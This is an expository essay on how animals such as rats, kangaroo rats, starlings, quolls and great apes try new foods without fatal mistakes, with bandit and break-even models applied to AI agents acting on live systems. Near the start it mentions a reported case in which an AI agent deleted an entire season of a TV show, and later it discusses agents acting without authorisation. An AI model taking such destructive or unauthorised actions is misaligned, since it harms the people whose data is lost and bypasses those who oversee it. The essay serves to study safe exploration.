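# How animals explore new foods and options without fatal mistakes, and lessons for AI agents

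## The problem of trying new things when some mistakes are final

Animals that eat many kinds of food often come across unfamiliar items, some of which are poisonous. An animal that refuses everything new may starve when its usual food runs out, but one that eats new foods freely may die from its first bad choice. AI agents, which are AI systems that act in a computer or physical environment to carry out a task, face the same kind of problem. Some of their actions, such as deleting the only copy of a file, cannot be undone.

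A wild Norway rat that finds an unfamiliar food stretches its neck towards it, sniffs it and touches it with its whiskers. It then takes a small piece and moves away (Modlinska and Stryjek, 2016, *Food Neophobia in Wild Rats (Rattus norvegicus) Inhabiting a Changeable Environment*). If no illness follows, it eats more. Rats have good reason to be cautious because they cannot vomit. "When a rat eats something, it's forever," says the neuroscientist Thomas Pritchard in Penn State's *probing question why do we prefer some foods over others*. He adds that a rat may wait up to 24 hours after its first nibble to find out whether the food makes it sick.

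An AI agent with access to a company's live file server might run a command that it has never used there. The command may clear out old temporary files, as intended, or erase work that exists nowhere else. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) describes a case in which this reportedly happened to a whole season of a Swedish reality show.

A rat and an AI agent can each learn what some untried options do only by trying them, and the harm may be permanent. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that if an agent can learn only by trying actions, any untried action could lead to "paradise or disaster", and the agent cannot predict which. A fatally poisoned rat can learn nothing more. An agent that wipes a server still runs and can be retrained by its developers, but retraining it won't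 recover the data that someone else lost.

### The omnivore's dilemma

Psychologists call the feeding version of this problem the omnivore's dilemma. LitCharts' study guide to Michael Pollan's *The Omnivore's Dilemma* traces the phrase to a 1976 paper by the psychologist Paul Rozin on how rats, humans and other animals select foods. *Dining with liberals and conservatives* summarises Rozin's idea that a new food may widen an animal's diet or kill the animal. *Brain evolution, the determinates of food choice, and the omnivore's dilemma* (2014) describes the same conflict as one between neophilia, the search for new items to eat, and neophobia, the reluctance to approach or eat something because it is new. In *Food choice and intake*, a review of feeding research, Day, Kyriazakis and Rogers (1998) argue that animals are also motivated to sample foods actively, to learn which ones help and which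 ones harm.

The dilemma is sharper for generalists, which eat many foods, than for specialists, which eat few. In the desert of California's Owens Valley, the kangaroo rat *Dipodomys microps* lives almost entirely on the salty leaves of a few related plants, chiefly shadscale, and has teeth and habits suited to that diet. Its neighbour *Dipodomys merriami*, also a kangaroo rat, eats the seeds of many plants. A generalist has to decide whether a strange item is food far more often than a specialist does, and no inherited list of safe foods could cover everything it meets. Rozin therefore suggested that the rat's ability to learn from illness is a generalist's adaptation, and that specialists might have less of it.

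*Food aversion learning in kangaroo rats* (Daly, Rauschenberger and Behrends, 1982) tested the suggestion on these two species. The researchers gave each animal unfamiliar shelled sunflower seeds for two hours, then injected half the animals with lithium chloride, a salt that causes temporary nausea, and the other half with ordinary salt solution. Two days later, the generalists that had been ill ate an average of 0.33 grams of the seeds, compared with 1.56 grams for those that had not. The specialists ate 1.96 and 2.33 grams, a difference too small to show any learning. A repeat with animals that had eaten a more varied diet in captivity found no difference between the species. In a third experiment, the generalists learned to avoid a new food after one illness, while the specialists needed two.

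The strongest evidence came when the researchers offered three new foods at once. In the first hour in which they ate any of the foods, nine of the 13 generalists tasted only one, and none tasted all three. Of the 13 specialists, four tasted one and five tasted all three. Tasting one at a time is safer because an animal that falls ill after eating three new foods cannot tell which one made it sick. The evidence for Rozin's idea is still modest. The two species also differed in how much they liked particular foods, which made several of the comparisons harder to interpret, and a difference between two species cannot establish a rule about generalists.

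Animals that face a sharper dilemma can be less afraid of novelty. *A large-scale study across the avian clade identifies ecological drivers of neophobia* compared 136 bird species and found that specialists were more neophobic, and that neophobia fell as diets grew broader. Its explanation is that specialists meet less variety and may perceive any change as more threatening. Among the kangaroo rats, by contrast, the specialist ate the sunflower seeds more readily when first offered them, although it was wary of unfamiliar wheat. A generalist needs a way to find out which new things are safe, and strong fear would often prevent that.

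### The same problem in the theory of learning

In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action, and receives a reward, a number that is high when things go well. The environment then moves to a new state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. While learning, the agent must divide its choices between exploration (trying uncertain actions to find out what they yield) and exploitation (using what it already knows). A rat exploits when it returns to a familiar grain store and explores when it bites into a strange berry.

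How an agent explores depends on its exploration prior, that is, what it assumes about untried options before it has any experience of them. A standard approach is "optimism in the face of uncertainty", as Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, explains in an overview of the field. The agent treats each option as if it were about as good as the evidence allows. In a simple version, the agent gives every option *a* a score and picks the highest:

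score(*a*) = average reward from *a* so far + *c*/√*N*(*a*)

Here *N*(*a*) is the number of times the agent has tried the option, and *c* is a constant that sets how strongly the agent favours the unknown. With *c* = 1, an option tried 100 times gets a bonus of 0.1, and an option tried once gets a bonus of 1. The bonus grows without limit as *N* approaches zero, so an agent that follows the formula tries everything at least once. This works very well for choosing between advertisements, but an animal that chose mushrooms this way would try every kind in the wood, including any deadly ones. Neophobia amounts to the opposite assumption, that unfamiliar options are dangerous. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes a theoretical counterpart, an idealised agent whose pessimism keeps it from causing unprecedented events.

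Researchers often judge exploration by regret: the reward a learner loses compared with the best policy over the same period. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) writes it as

Regret(*T*) = Σ (*V*(π\*) − *V*(π*ₜ*)), summed over *t* = 1 to *T*

where *V*(π\*) is the value of the best policy and *V*(π*ₜ*) the value of the policy that the learner follows at step *t*. The comparison may also be with the policy of a mentor, a trusted person or system that the agent can ask what to do. The usual goal is for average regret per step to approach zero as time goes on, and this goal tolerates any single disaster. A learner that loses 1,000 units of reward on its first step and nothing afterwards has an average regret of 0.001 after a million steps. On paper it has done well. If the first step was fatal, the other 999,999 never took place.

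The classical proofs that such methods find the best policy typically require the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, as *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* notes, and one fatal trial makes that impossible. Work on reinforcement learning typically avoids this problem by assuming either that no action has irreversible effects or that something resets the agent at the start of each episode, as Plaut and colleagues point out. Both assumptions hold in a video game but fail on a live server, and they can fail in milder settings too. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* that a health app that experiments clumsily on its user may lose the user for good.

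### What makes an error irreversible

An irreversible error is a mistake after which the earlier state cannot be restored. Death is the clear case. With computer systems the boundary is harder to draw, because the same command may be harmless in one place and final in another. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration of what an agent has changed:

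- A full record of the earlier state must exist.
- The agent, or whoever it acts for, must already be able to write that state back without another person's help.
- No outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A backup therefore protects against fewer mistakes than people tend to assume. It cannot recall an email that someone has read. Restoring a backup can also destroy work. When the researchers restored a saved copy of a file, they erased the edits another person had made since it was saved.

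*No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) distinguishes damage that an agent's tools cannot undo, such as deletions and messages sent to outsiders, from acts that were wrong because nobody had authorised them. Unauthorised acts can also be final, even when their effects can be reversed. If an agent changes a setting that needed a committee's approval, someone can change the setting back, but the agent will still have acted without approval.

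It is also hard to tell in advance which actions are irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi drew up a draft register of 536 tools that agents use and put 115 of them in the least reversible of five classes. One of them then rated 148 of the tools again with the help of an AI system. Only 75 of the new ratings matched the register, and 67 put the tool in a less reversible class. The second rating was not independent, and the comparison does not show which ratings were right. It does suggest that an agent using a list of dangerous actions relies on a good deal of unsettled judgement. Calls that the register does not cover default to the least reversible class.

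### The steps by which animals handle the problem

No single defence protects an animal against everything it might eat. Caution works as a series of steps, each of which removes part of the danger:

1. Judge the risk: the animal weighs what a new food might bring against the chance that it kills, and against the cost of going without.
2. Notice novelty: it recognises that the food is unfamiliar and holds back for a while.
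3. Take little: it samples, which means that it eats a limited amount in order to learn about the food.
4. Trace the harm: if it falls ill hours later, it links the illness to the right food, which rats do largely by flavour (conditioned taste aversion).
5. Remember it: it avoids that food at later meetings, often after a single bad experience.
6. Use others' experience: it learns from animals that have already eaten the food and so runs fewer of the risks itself.

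Eating a small sample of a new food protects an animal only if the dose is too weak to kill it. To learn from the sample, the animal must also get sick soon enough and badly enough to connect the illness with the food.

### Survivors and their descendants

Very many animals die from mistakes they make while exploring. Since the 1940s, pest controllers have killed rats with poisons that stop blood from clotting. Modlinska and Pisula (2020), in *The Norway rat, from an obnoxious pest to a laboratory pet*, explain that these poisons act slowly, so rats swallow a lethal dose before they feel any symptoms. Older, faster poisons worked less well because rats quickly learned to avoid the taste. Similarly, predators die when their first meal of an unfamiliar prey contains a lethal dose, as many Australian animals have after biting a cane toad.

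A rat population can absorb such losses. A female has three to five litters a year of seven or eight pups, or 21 to 40 young, and a rat lives on average for little more than a year. In a stable population, most of those young must die without replacing their parents, from all causes combined. Modlinska and Pisula report that large rat populations have by now acquired genetic resistance to the slow poisons. The rats that lacked resistance died without learning anything from the bait, and today's rats descend from the survivors.

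The caution seen in experiments probably has a similar history. *Food selection*, by Galef, notes that natural selection shapes how animals respond to flavours, and several researchers have proposed that human poisoning campaigns produced the rat's wariness of new food. In support, Modlinska and Stryjek cite rat species that do not depend on people for food, have never faced poison and show no such wariness. Norway rats on an island cut off from human influence for over a century did not show it either. However, the island study measured only how much bait the rats took, and rats on rubbish tips, where food changes constantly, also seem to lack the fear. Habituation to variety could explain some of these cases just as well as a history without poison.

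Natural selection has not given animals a general ability to choose nutritious food. Galef's review *A contrarian view of the wisdom of the body* found that well-fed animals cannot reliably choose an adequate diet from several foods. Animals short of a nutrient mostly fail to pick out the one food that contains it, though sodium is a clear exception.

Studying living animals therefore makes their defences look more effective than they are, because the animals those defences failed are no longer there to observe. It also hides the deaths in earlier generations that made today's rats cautious. No developer could accept that method of learning on customers' live data. Simulation is one substitute. Gazi and colleagues describe how the system that beat champion human racers at the driving game Gran Turismo trained entirely in simulation, where it could crash any number of times, before its developers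 deployed it with no further learning. That worked because the simulator closely matched the world in which the system had to perform.

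## Deciding whether a new option is worth the risk

Whether an animal with a safe food should try a new one depends on how good the familiar food is, how much better the new one might be, and how likely the new one is to kill it. If the animal could recover from the harm, it also matters how many more meals it will eat.

### The arithmetic of a single trial

Suppose that a familiar food yields *a* units of benefit per meal and that the animal has *n* meals left in its life. A new food kills with probability *q*. If it does not kill, there is a probability *g* that it is better than the familiar food by *b* units per meal. If it is no better, the animal goes back to its old diet, having lost nothing. One meal settles the question for good. The average total benefit is then:

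- *na* if the animal keeps to the familiar food
- (1 − *q*) × *n*(*a* + *gb*) if it tries the new one

Trying gives the larger total only when

*q* < *gb* / (*a* + *gb*)

With *a* = 1, *b* = 0.2 and *g* = 0.5, the limit is 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. At a 5% risk of death, trying the new food yields an average of 1.045 units for each meal the animal had ahead of it, compared with 1 unit for staying. At a 10% risk it yields 0.99, so the animal does better to leave the food alone.

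The number of meals left drops out of the formula because death and a better diet both affect every later meal. Having more meals left increases the value of a discovery and the loss from death in the same proportion, so an animal with ten meals left and one with 10,000 left face the same 9% limit.

The quality of the familiar food matters a great deal. If supplies of it have dwindled until *a* is only 0.1, the limit rises to 50%. With no other food at all, any chance of survival is worth taking. *An adaptive response to uncertainty can lead to weight gain*, a modelling study of how much fat animals should store, uses a formula of the same form. It calculates the extra risk of death at which an animal would be indifferent between its present state and one with more food in reserve:

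tolerable risk = 1 − *V*(now) / *V*(after the gain)

Here *V* is the animal's reproductive value, or how much it is expected to reproduce before it dies. For a well-fed animal, extra food might raise *V* from 0.90 to 0.91, which justifies a risk of death of up to about 1%. For a starving animal, the same food might raise *V* from 0.2 to 0.8, which justifies a risk of up to 75%.

The result is very different when the animal can recover from the harm. Suppose the new food never kills but has a 50% chance of causing an illness that loses the animal 10 units, and the other numbers stay the same. The average loss from trying it is 5 units. The average gain is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.05 units, for each remaining meal, so trying it is worthwhile once more than 100 meals remain. An animal with 1,000 meals ahead would have an average net gain of 45 units. The same animal should refuse a food with a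 50% chance of killing it, however long it might otherwise live.

### How small risks add up

Most animals try more than one new food in their lives. If each trial carries an independent risk *q*, the chance of surviving *m* trials is (1 − *q*)*ᵐ*. An animal has a 37% chance of surviving 100 trials at 1% risk each, and about a 39% chance of surviving ten trials at the 9% limit. To have a 95% chance of surviving 100 trials, it would need to keep the risk of each to about 0.05%. At any fixed risk above zero, the chance of survival falls towards zero as the number of trials grows. Theorists have proved related results about learning agents that explore everything.

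The 9% limit on risk assumed that new foods would improve the animal's diet by an average of 10%. If the expected improvement is smaller, the limit is lower, and even a 1% risk of death is worth taking only if the animal can expect to improve its current diet by more than about 1%. Early discoveries may improve it that much. Once an animal eats well, it has less to gain and should turn down trials that it would have accepted when its diet was poor.

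The single-trial formula also assumes that a food is safe if an animal survives its first meal of it. That is reasonable if all items of the food are deadly or all are harmless. If individual items vary, every meal is a new trial, and a food that kills once in a hundred meals leaves only 37% of its eaters alive after a hundred. Birds seem to dislike this variation. *Learning about aposematic prey* (Skelhorn, Halpin and Rowe, 2016), a review of how predators deal with toxic prey, describes an experiment in which birds attacked prey less often when its toxicity varied between individuals. The review suggests that the birds were reducing the risk of eating a highly toxic one.

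Averages can make a gamble look better than it is. *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* compares three strategies that produce the same average number of offspring, and finds that the more a strategy's results vary, the lower its evolutionary fitness. The study concludes that organisms facing uncertainty should behave like pessimists. One general reason is that growth multiplies over generations. A family line that triples in a good year and shrinks to a third in a bad one ends up back where it started, even though its average yearly multiplier is 1.67.

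Berger-Tal and Avgar (2012), in *The Glass is Half-Full*, reached the opposite conclusion for animals arriving in an unfamiliar environment. In their simulation, animals that overestimated the quality of the environment did better than those that underestimated it, because optimists explored more and so learned its true quality sooner. When the animals could remember where the good patches were, optimists did better even than those with an unbiased estimate. The two results are compatible because Berger-Tal and Avgar modelled the quality of food patches, not the risk of poisoning, and an animal still learns something useful from visiting a disappointing patch.

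### Bandit models of foraging

An animal can often try a food several times and decide after each attempt whether to go on. Mathematicians study such choices as bandit problems, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler with a limited number of plays faces machines with unknown payouts and must balance exploration against exploitation. *Exploration-exploitation models and the evolution of animal signals*, a summary by biologist Thomas Sherratt, gives the example of a visitor to Ottawa who can return to the first satisfactory restaurant or try a different one each night. Exploring makes more sense on a long stay, because the visitor has more evenings to use what they learn. Clinicians face the same problem in choosing when to move trial patients from the control treatment to a promising drug.

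Sherratt's 2011 paper, *The optimal sampling strategy for unfamiliar prey*, applies this reasoning to predators that meet an unfamiliar kind of prey, which may be toxic or bad-tasting. Each attack may provide a meal and gives the predator some information about whether the prey is worth attacking in future. Hämäläinen and Thorogood (2020), in *The signal detection problem of aposematic prey revisited*, explain that in models of this type, the predator revises its expectations after each attack. Its decision to attack depends on how likely it thinks the prey is to be toxic and how often it expects to meet that prey again.

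In a simple model of this kind, attacking a palatable prey is worth 1 unit, attacking a defended one is worth -1.5, and passing the prey by is worth 0. The predator does not know what proportion of the prey is palatable. Modelers often represent this uncertainty with a beta distribution, whose two parameters work like counts of the palatable and defended prey met so far. If both start at 1, the predator initially treats every proportion from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After each attack it adds 1 to the matching count, and it estimates the chance that the next prey is palatable by dividing the palatable count by the total. The estimate starts at 1/2, and the first attack moves it to 2/3 if the prey is palatable or 1/3 if it is defended.

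The best policy comes from dynamic programming, a method that starts at the last decision and works backwards. It needs a finite horizon, which here means a known number of encounters left:

1. At the last encounter, information has no further use. A predator with no experience of the prey expects 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1.5, a loss of 0.25 units, and should refuse.
2. With three encounters left, an attack still loses 0.25 units on average. Half the time, however, the prey turns out to be palatable, and the predator can then expect another 0.42 units from the two encounters that remain. Half of 0.42 is 0.21, which does not cover the loss, so the predator should still refuse.
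3. With four encounters left, a palatable first prey makes the remaining three worth 0.67 units. Half of that is 0.33, which more than covers the loss, so the predator should attack.

With the same beliefs about the prey, the predator therefore attacks if it expects four encounters but refuses if it expects three. If the first prey it attacks is defended, it should stop, because only three encounters remain and its estimate has fallen to 1/3. If it expected enough further encounters, it would try again even after a bad start.

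This approach replaced a much simpler assumption, proposed by the naturalist Fritz Müller in 1879, that predators attack a fixed number of defended prey before learning to avoid them. Two defended species that look alike could then share those losses. Aubier and Sherratt (2015), in *Diversity in Müllerian mimicry*, point out that experiments have not supported the fixed number. A predator that follows the optimal sampling strategy attacks a variable number, and under some conditions it refuses an unfamiliar prey from the start. Neophobia can therefore result from weighing costs and benefits, without a separate fear of new things.

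An animal may also be able to judge from appearance, before the first bite, whether a food is worth the risk. Penacchio, Hämäläinen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive ecology of surprise in predator–prey interactions*, describe a predator that initially puts the chance that a prey is unprofitable at 10%, then raises it to 90% when it sees that the prey is red. For this change, the predator must take red to be 81 times as likely on an unprofitable prey as on a profitable one. If it considers red equally likely on both, seeing the colour doesn't change its belief, and it would have to attack to find out.

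### Prey abundance and predator age

The model makes two main predictions. A predator should attack more of an unfamiliar, unpalatable prey before rejecting it if that prey is common, because it will have many chances to use what it learns. Younger predators should explore more than older ones because they have more encounters ahead of them.

There is good evidence that the abundance of a defended prey affects how much of it predators sample. In *When more is less*, Speed, Wiley and colleagues offered chickens different numbers of unpalatable prey, and the birds attacked more of them when more were present. The researchers calculated that the extra attacks could do the prey substantial harm, although this harm mattered less as the total number of available prey rose. Hämäläinen and Thorogood cite this experiment alongside three others, published between 2000 and 2004, in which predators also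 sampled more of a defended prey when it was more abundant.

All four experiments appeared before Sherratt's model, so it explains their results but did not predict them. Signal detection theory may also explain them. It treats each attack as a decision about which of two categories an uncertain object belongs to. The predator's threshold for attacking depends on how common each type of prey is and on the consequences of each kind of mistake. Hämäläinen and Thorogood note that this idea had led to little experimental work by 2020. Showing that predators attack a type of prey more when it is more common does not establish that they value information about the future. It would help to vary how often predators can expect to meet a type of prey later while keeping its present abundance constant.

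The prediction about age has less support. Sherratt's summary presents bandit models as an explanation of why younger animals are typically readier to approach novel objects, again a pattern biologists already knew. Age differences can also have other causes, including how much an animal has already seen.

Hämäläinen and Thorogood combined three experiments on 79 wild-caught great tits, 39 in their first year and 40 adults. The birds searched for small pieces of almond inside paper packets. Packets marked with a cross held plain almond and were hard to see against a background of printed crosses. Packets marked with a square stood out and held almond soaked in bitter quinine. In each trial a bird could attack 12 or 16 packets, depending on the experiment.

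Eating up to seven of the bitter packets did not reliably improve a bird's choices in the next trial. Eating eight to 20 did, and eating more than about 20 made no further difference. The researchers found no evidence that age or body mass affected how birds learned from what they had eaten.

This does not refute Sherratt's prediction, which is about how much an animal is willing to sample. Each bird attacked a fixed number of packets, so the experiments could not show whether young birds would have gone on sampling for longer. The two types of packet were also equally common, so the experiments could not test the effect of abundance. But the slow learning does show a limit of sampling, because a bird that needed eight squares to learn would have died before learning if the squares had been deadly.

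Separating age from experience is even harder in the wild. Thompson and Portugal (2025) put out artificial prey and found that predators attacked black-and-yellow models containing quinine less often than palatable green ones in later trials. They list the arrival of juveniles as one possible explanation for the attack rates, because the predators at a site are not the same individuals from month to month.

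### Hunger and toxic prey

Predators that have learned a prey is toxic still eat it, and they eat more of it when they need food more. The best evidence comes from starlings feeding on mealworms.

Barnett, Skelhorn and colleagues (2012), in *Educated predators make strategic decisions to eat defended prey*, trained six wild-caught starlings to tell three types of mealworm apart by the colour of a paper disc beneath the dish. They injected the worms with water (harmless), a 1% quinine solution (mildly toxic) or a 3% solution (more toxic). In each daily session, they offered each bird six worms of each type, one at a time. Over the last three days of training, the birds ate an average of 15.2 of the 18 harmless worms, 7.8 of the mildly toxic ones and 3 of the more toxic ones.

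The researchers then cut the birds' rations, aiming for a loss of about half a gram a day. As the birds lost weight, they ate a greater number of toxic worms, until each bird ate all 18 worms in a session. They reached that point after losing between 1.5% and 8.2% of their normal mass. Until then, they still ate more of the mildly toxic worms than of the more toxic ones, so hunger had not made them forget which worms were worse.

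When the researchers raised the rations again, the birds kept eating everything for some time. They were significantly heavier on the last day they ate all 18 worms than on the first.

Other experiments changed the birds' needs or the food itself:

- Chatelain, Halpin and Rowe (2013), in *Ambient temperature influences birds' decisions to eat toxic prey*, cooled starlings from 20 °C to 6 °C, and the birds ate more mealworms that they knew to contain quinine. Heavier birds increased their intake faster than lighter ones, possibly because they needed more nutrients in the cold.
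- Halpin, Skelhorn and Rowe (2014), in *Increased predation of nutrient-enriched aposematic prey*, made a toxic prey more nutritious. Starlings ate more of it, and they cut back when the enrichment stopped.
- *Predators' decisions to eat defended prey* varied the size of the harmless mealworms. A starling would need about 97 small ones a day to meet its energy needs, compared with 68 large ones. Skelhorn and colleagues report that birds ate more toxic prey when the alternative offered less nutrition.

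The experiment with small mealworms matches the break-even formula most closely. Smaller harmless worms lower the value of the familiar food, *a*, so a higher risk is worth taking under the formula. Skelhorn and colleagues also describe an effect in the other direction, in which starlings ate fewer toxic prey when their bodies still contained toxin.

All of these birds were choosing among prey they had already learned about, and the quinine doses were only mildly toxic. The experiments therefore do not show that a hungry animal will take a bigger chance on something unknown. Skelhorn and colleagues predict that energy reserves and toxin burden also affect whether animals sample unfamiliar prey, but they say this still needs testing.

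### What the models leave out

In a basic bandit model, a bad choice does some harm, but the animal survives to choose again. This assumption is reasonable for quinine, and the prediction that young animals should explore more depends on it. A longer future gives an animal more time to benefit from a discovery, but if the harm can be fatal, the animal also has more to lose. In the single-trial formula, these two effects cancel exactly, so being young no longer favors exploring. Skelhorn and colleagues object that sampling models tend to treat prey as either beneficial or harmful, when real prey covers a whole range and some toxic species contain nutrients that a predator cannot get elsewhere.

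Some foraging models do include death. In *The Impact of Detoxification Costs and Predation Risk on Foraging*, a predator can starve, be eaten or exceed the toxin burden its body can tolerate. The model predicts that deaths from overdose are extremely rare, which agrees with experiments showing that birds manage their toxin intake accurately. However, the model includes only the predator's energy reserves and toxin burden, not its beliefs about unfamiliar prey, so the low death rate applies to animals that already know roughly what they are eating. Other models let predators taste prey before swallowing it.

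The decision is also harder in a changing environment. The worked example assumed that the proportion of palatable prey stays the same, so a predator can stop sampling for good once it has learned enough. Hämäläinen and Thorogood point out that if prey becomes more or less toxic over time, old information loses its value and occasional further sampling may be worthwhile. Skelhorn and colleagues suggest that predators may gain more from collecting information in changing environments than in stable ones. If the prey may be deadly, though, sampling it again to see whether it has changed is as risky as trying it for the first time.

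Researchers also don't know whether animals do anything like these calculations. Skelhorn and colleagues wrote in 2016 that there was not enough evidence to tell whether real predators use the decision rules in the models. An animal could behave almost optimally by following a simple inherited rule, such as eating more toxic prey when its reserves are low.

### The same calculation for an AI agent

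Dynamic programming also underlies much of reinforcement learning. In *Enriching behavioral ecology with reinforcement learning methods*, Frankenhuis, Panchanathan and Barto (2019) use this connection to study how evolution and individual development each contribute to solving problems that involve a sequence of decisions. The break-even formula applies directly to an AI agent, provided that *a* includes everything that would be lost, even what belongs to other people.

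For an agent on a live server, that usually makes the acceptable risk very small. Suppose an unfamiliar clean-up command would make the server run 0.1% better on average, but could at worst permanently erase everything on it. The highest acceptable risk is then about 0.1%. The limit is even lower when the risk compounds, because many copies of an agent may run the same command. At a risk of 0.01% per run, there is only a 37% chance that 10,000 independent runs would all avoid disaster.

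The agent's developers would also need to know *q*, and a run of trials without a disaster is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If the true risk were 3%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no disaster in 100 trials. To rule out a risk above 0.1% with 95% confidence, the developers would need about 3,000 trials without a disaster. Those trials would have to take place where a disaster does no lasting damage and the conditions match those of the live server.

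## Where starting caution comes from

Few learners can safely run the thousands of trials needed to measure a small risk of disaster, so their safety depends heavily on how cautious they are before the first one. Animals inherit some of that caution from ancestors that survived, and learn more from illnesses they survive. An AI agent's starting caution comes from its training, where it can learn from recorded mistakes that harmed the people who made them, or from mistakes in a simulator, which harm nobody.

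### Bitter tastes

Many animals reject bitter tastes without learning to. Most natural toxins are bitter, as Johnson (2000) notes in the doctoral thesis *Food Neophobia in Rhesus macaques (Macaca mulatta)*, so an animal that spits out bitter food avoids many poisons it has never encountered.

Bitterness is an imperfect guide to poison. *Differences in novel food response between Pongo and Pan* (Forss, Motes-Rodrigo and colleagues, 2019) notes that primates cannot detect every poison by taste, and some bitter foods are harmless. Primates also sometimes accept bitter food. Wild chimpanzees at Budongo in Uganda eat bitter seeds, and captive ones lick nuts coated with Bitrex, a bitter additive.

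A rule can be wrong most of the time and still be worth following. In the earlier single-trial example, the highest acceptable risk of death was about 9%, or one in 11. If two in every 11 bitter foods were deadly, that animal should refuse them all, even though nine of every 11 refusals would be mistakes.

Inherited warnings can also disappear when a species no longer needs them. Researchers sequenced taste-receptor genes in all three species of vampire bat and 11 other bats. Discover reports that the vampire bats had significantly fewer working bitter receptors than fruit- and insect-eating bats, and more broken remnants of the genes. This is probably because an animal living on fresh blood rarely meets a bitter poison, so a mutation that breaks a bitter receptor does it little harm. Akst's *Vampire Bats Lack Bitter Taste* gives other examples of taste matching diet, such as cats, which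 cannot taste sweetness.

### Vampire bats and taste aversion

The readiness to link a taste with later illness is widespread among mammals, but vampire bats also seem to lack it. Ratcliffe, Fenton and Galef (2003) compared the common vampire bat with three bat species with broader diets, one that eats insects and two that eat fruit. All three readily learned to avoid a new flavour that came before illness, but the vampire bat did not.

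According to Science News' *Vampire bats don't learn from bad lunch*, the generalists received food flavoured with cinnamon, and the vampire bats received cow's blood containing citric acid. This difference could have affected the result, but *Lack of Taste Aversion in Vampire Bats* (McNitt and Trail, 2006) reports that fruit-eating bats also formed strong aversions to citric acid. Vampire bats could taste it too, since those in the control groups drank less flavoured blood than plain blood. Vampire bats injected with lithium chloride still drank appreciable amounts of both.

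A general inability to learn is unlikely to explain why vampire bats don't learn taste aversions. *The role of past experience in development of feeding behavior* notes that they have some of the largest brains for their body size of any bat, and attributes the lack of taste-aversion learning to their extreme diet. Together with the slower learning of the specialist kangaroo rat, this result supports the idea that selection maintains taste-aversion learning where diets are varied. But the bat experiment included only one specialist, which differs from the other bats in more than its diet.

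### Quolls that avoid toads from birth

Inherited caution can also evolve quickly. The northern quoll, a squirrel-sized marsupial predator, often dies after biting a poisonous cane toad, yet some populations have survived alongside toads for 70 years or more. Kelly and Phillips (2017), in *Get smart*, compared quolls from these populations with quolls from toad-free areas. The quolls from toad-infested areas spent less time investigating a toad than a control prey item, and did not attack it. Those from toad-free areas varied in their responses, and many attacked.

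This comparison could not show whether the quolls had inherited their caution or learned it. To find out, the same researchers bred toad-averse quolls from Queensland with quolls from a toad-free island and offered the offspring a toad leg (Kelly and Phillips, 2019, *Targeted gene flow and rapid adaptation in an endangered marsupial*). Most would not touch it, according to Scientific American's *Speeding Up Evolution to Save an Australian Marsupial from Toxic Toads*. The researchers concluded that the young had inherited the aversion rather than learned it from their mothers. The trait may also be dominant, meaning that a copy from one parent would be enough.

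Quolls have little chance to learn from experience that toads are deadly, because even nibbling one is enough to kill a quoll, according to Pursuit, the University of Melbourne's research magazine. The population can become more cautious as the quolls that attack toads die, but only if some quolls already hesitate to attack.

In May 2017, the researchers released 54 quolls on toad-infested Indian Island, including toad-averse animals, naive ones and hybrids. Eleven months later, they estimated that only 16 quolls lived there, including offspring that seemed to avoid toads. *No outbreeding depression in a trial of targeted gene flow* (2020) describes the aversion as heritable but present in only a small number of quolls.

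Caution towards a new danger can also extend to harmless things. Caller and Brown (2013), in *Evolutionary Responses to Invasion*, found that rainbow fish from waters with cane toads were already reluctant to attack toad tadpoles when testing began. The fish also attacked fewer native tadpoles, so they were passing up harmless food.

### Great apes alone with a strange food

Closely related species can differ in how readily they try something new. Forss and colleagues tested 134 great apes at 12 zoos and a sanctuary. Each ape had two minutes, almost always alone, with blue mashed potato topped with black olives. The potato looked strange but had little taste, and the olives were bitter. In a control test, the researchers offered a familiar fruit. The table shows the share of each species that ate each food.

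| Species | Apes tested | Familiar fruit | Blue potato | Olives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonobo | 23 | 96% | 39% | 35% |
| Chimpanzee | 69 | 97% | 46% | 59% |
| Sumatran orangutan | 21 | 100% | 71% | 76% |
| Bornean orangutan | 21 | 91% | 77% | 77% |

Both orangutan species ate the blue potato significantly more often than bonobos and chimpanzees. For the olives, only the differences between bonobos and the two orangutan species were significant. Chimpanzees were the most likely to sniff the food before tasting it. Among apes of all species that tasted the food, adults aged 11 to 40 did so sooner than younger or older animals.

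Forss and colleagues attribute the species difference to social life. Chimpanzees and bonobos live in communities, so an ape that waits can often watch another eat first. Orangutans spend much of their adult lives alone, so they must try new foods themselves or go without them. If this explanation is right, the more social apes can be more neophobic because their companions take some of the risks.

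The results fit this explanation but cannot establish it. The two orangutan species are close relatives, as are chimpanzees and bonobos, so the four species provide little more than one comparison between two branches of the ape family. Any other difference between the branches could produce the same pattern. The researchers also collected the orangutan data two or more years before the rest, at mostly different zoos.

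Diet is a less likely cause, since all four species eat a wide range of foods. Its effect on neophobia is also uncertain. In the earlier comparison of 136 bird species, those with broader diets tended to be less neophobic, but *A large-scale study across the avian clade identifies ecological drivers of neophobia* reports that only three species had very broad diets, and two of those were highly neophobic.

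### Caution learned from illness

An animal might also begin life fairly bold and become neophobic through experience. Johnson proposed that this happens in monkeys with varied diets. A young monkey develops a conditioned taste aversion to each food that makes it ill, and after enough of these experiences it becomes wary of anything new. Earlier rat experiments that Johnson reviews provide some support. Rats that had learned to avoid one flavour after illness became warier of other unfamiliar flavours as well, and newly weaned rats did not show the neophobia that older ones did.

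Johnson tested several predictions on rhesus macaques. Most lived on an island off South Carolina, where they received monkey chow daily but also foraged for wild food. The experimenter tossed half a chow biscuit to each of 120 monkeys, either plain or altered to look or smell strange, and noted whether the monkey finally ate it or dropped it. In groups of 30, eight monkeys dropped the plain biscuit, 11 dropped a red one, 10 dropped a lemon-scented one and 18 dropped one that was both.

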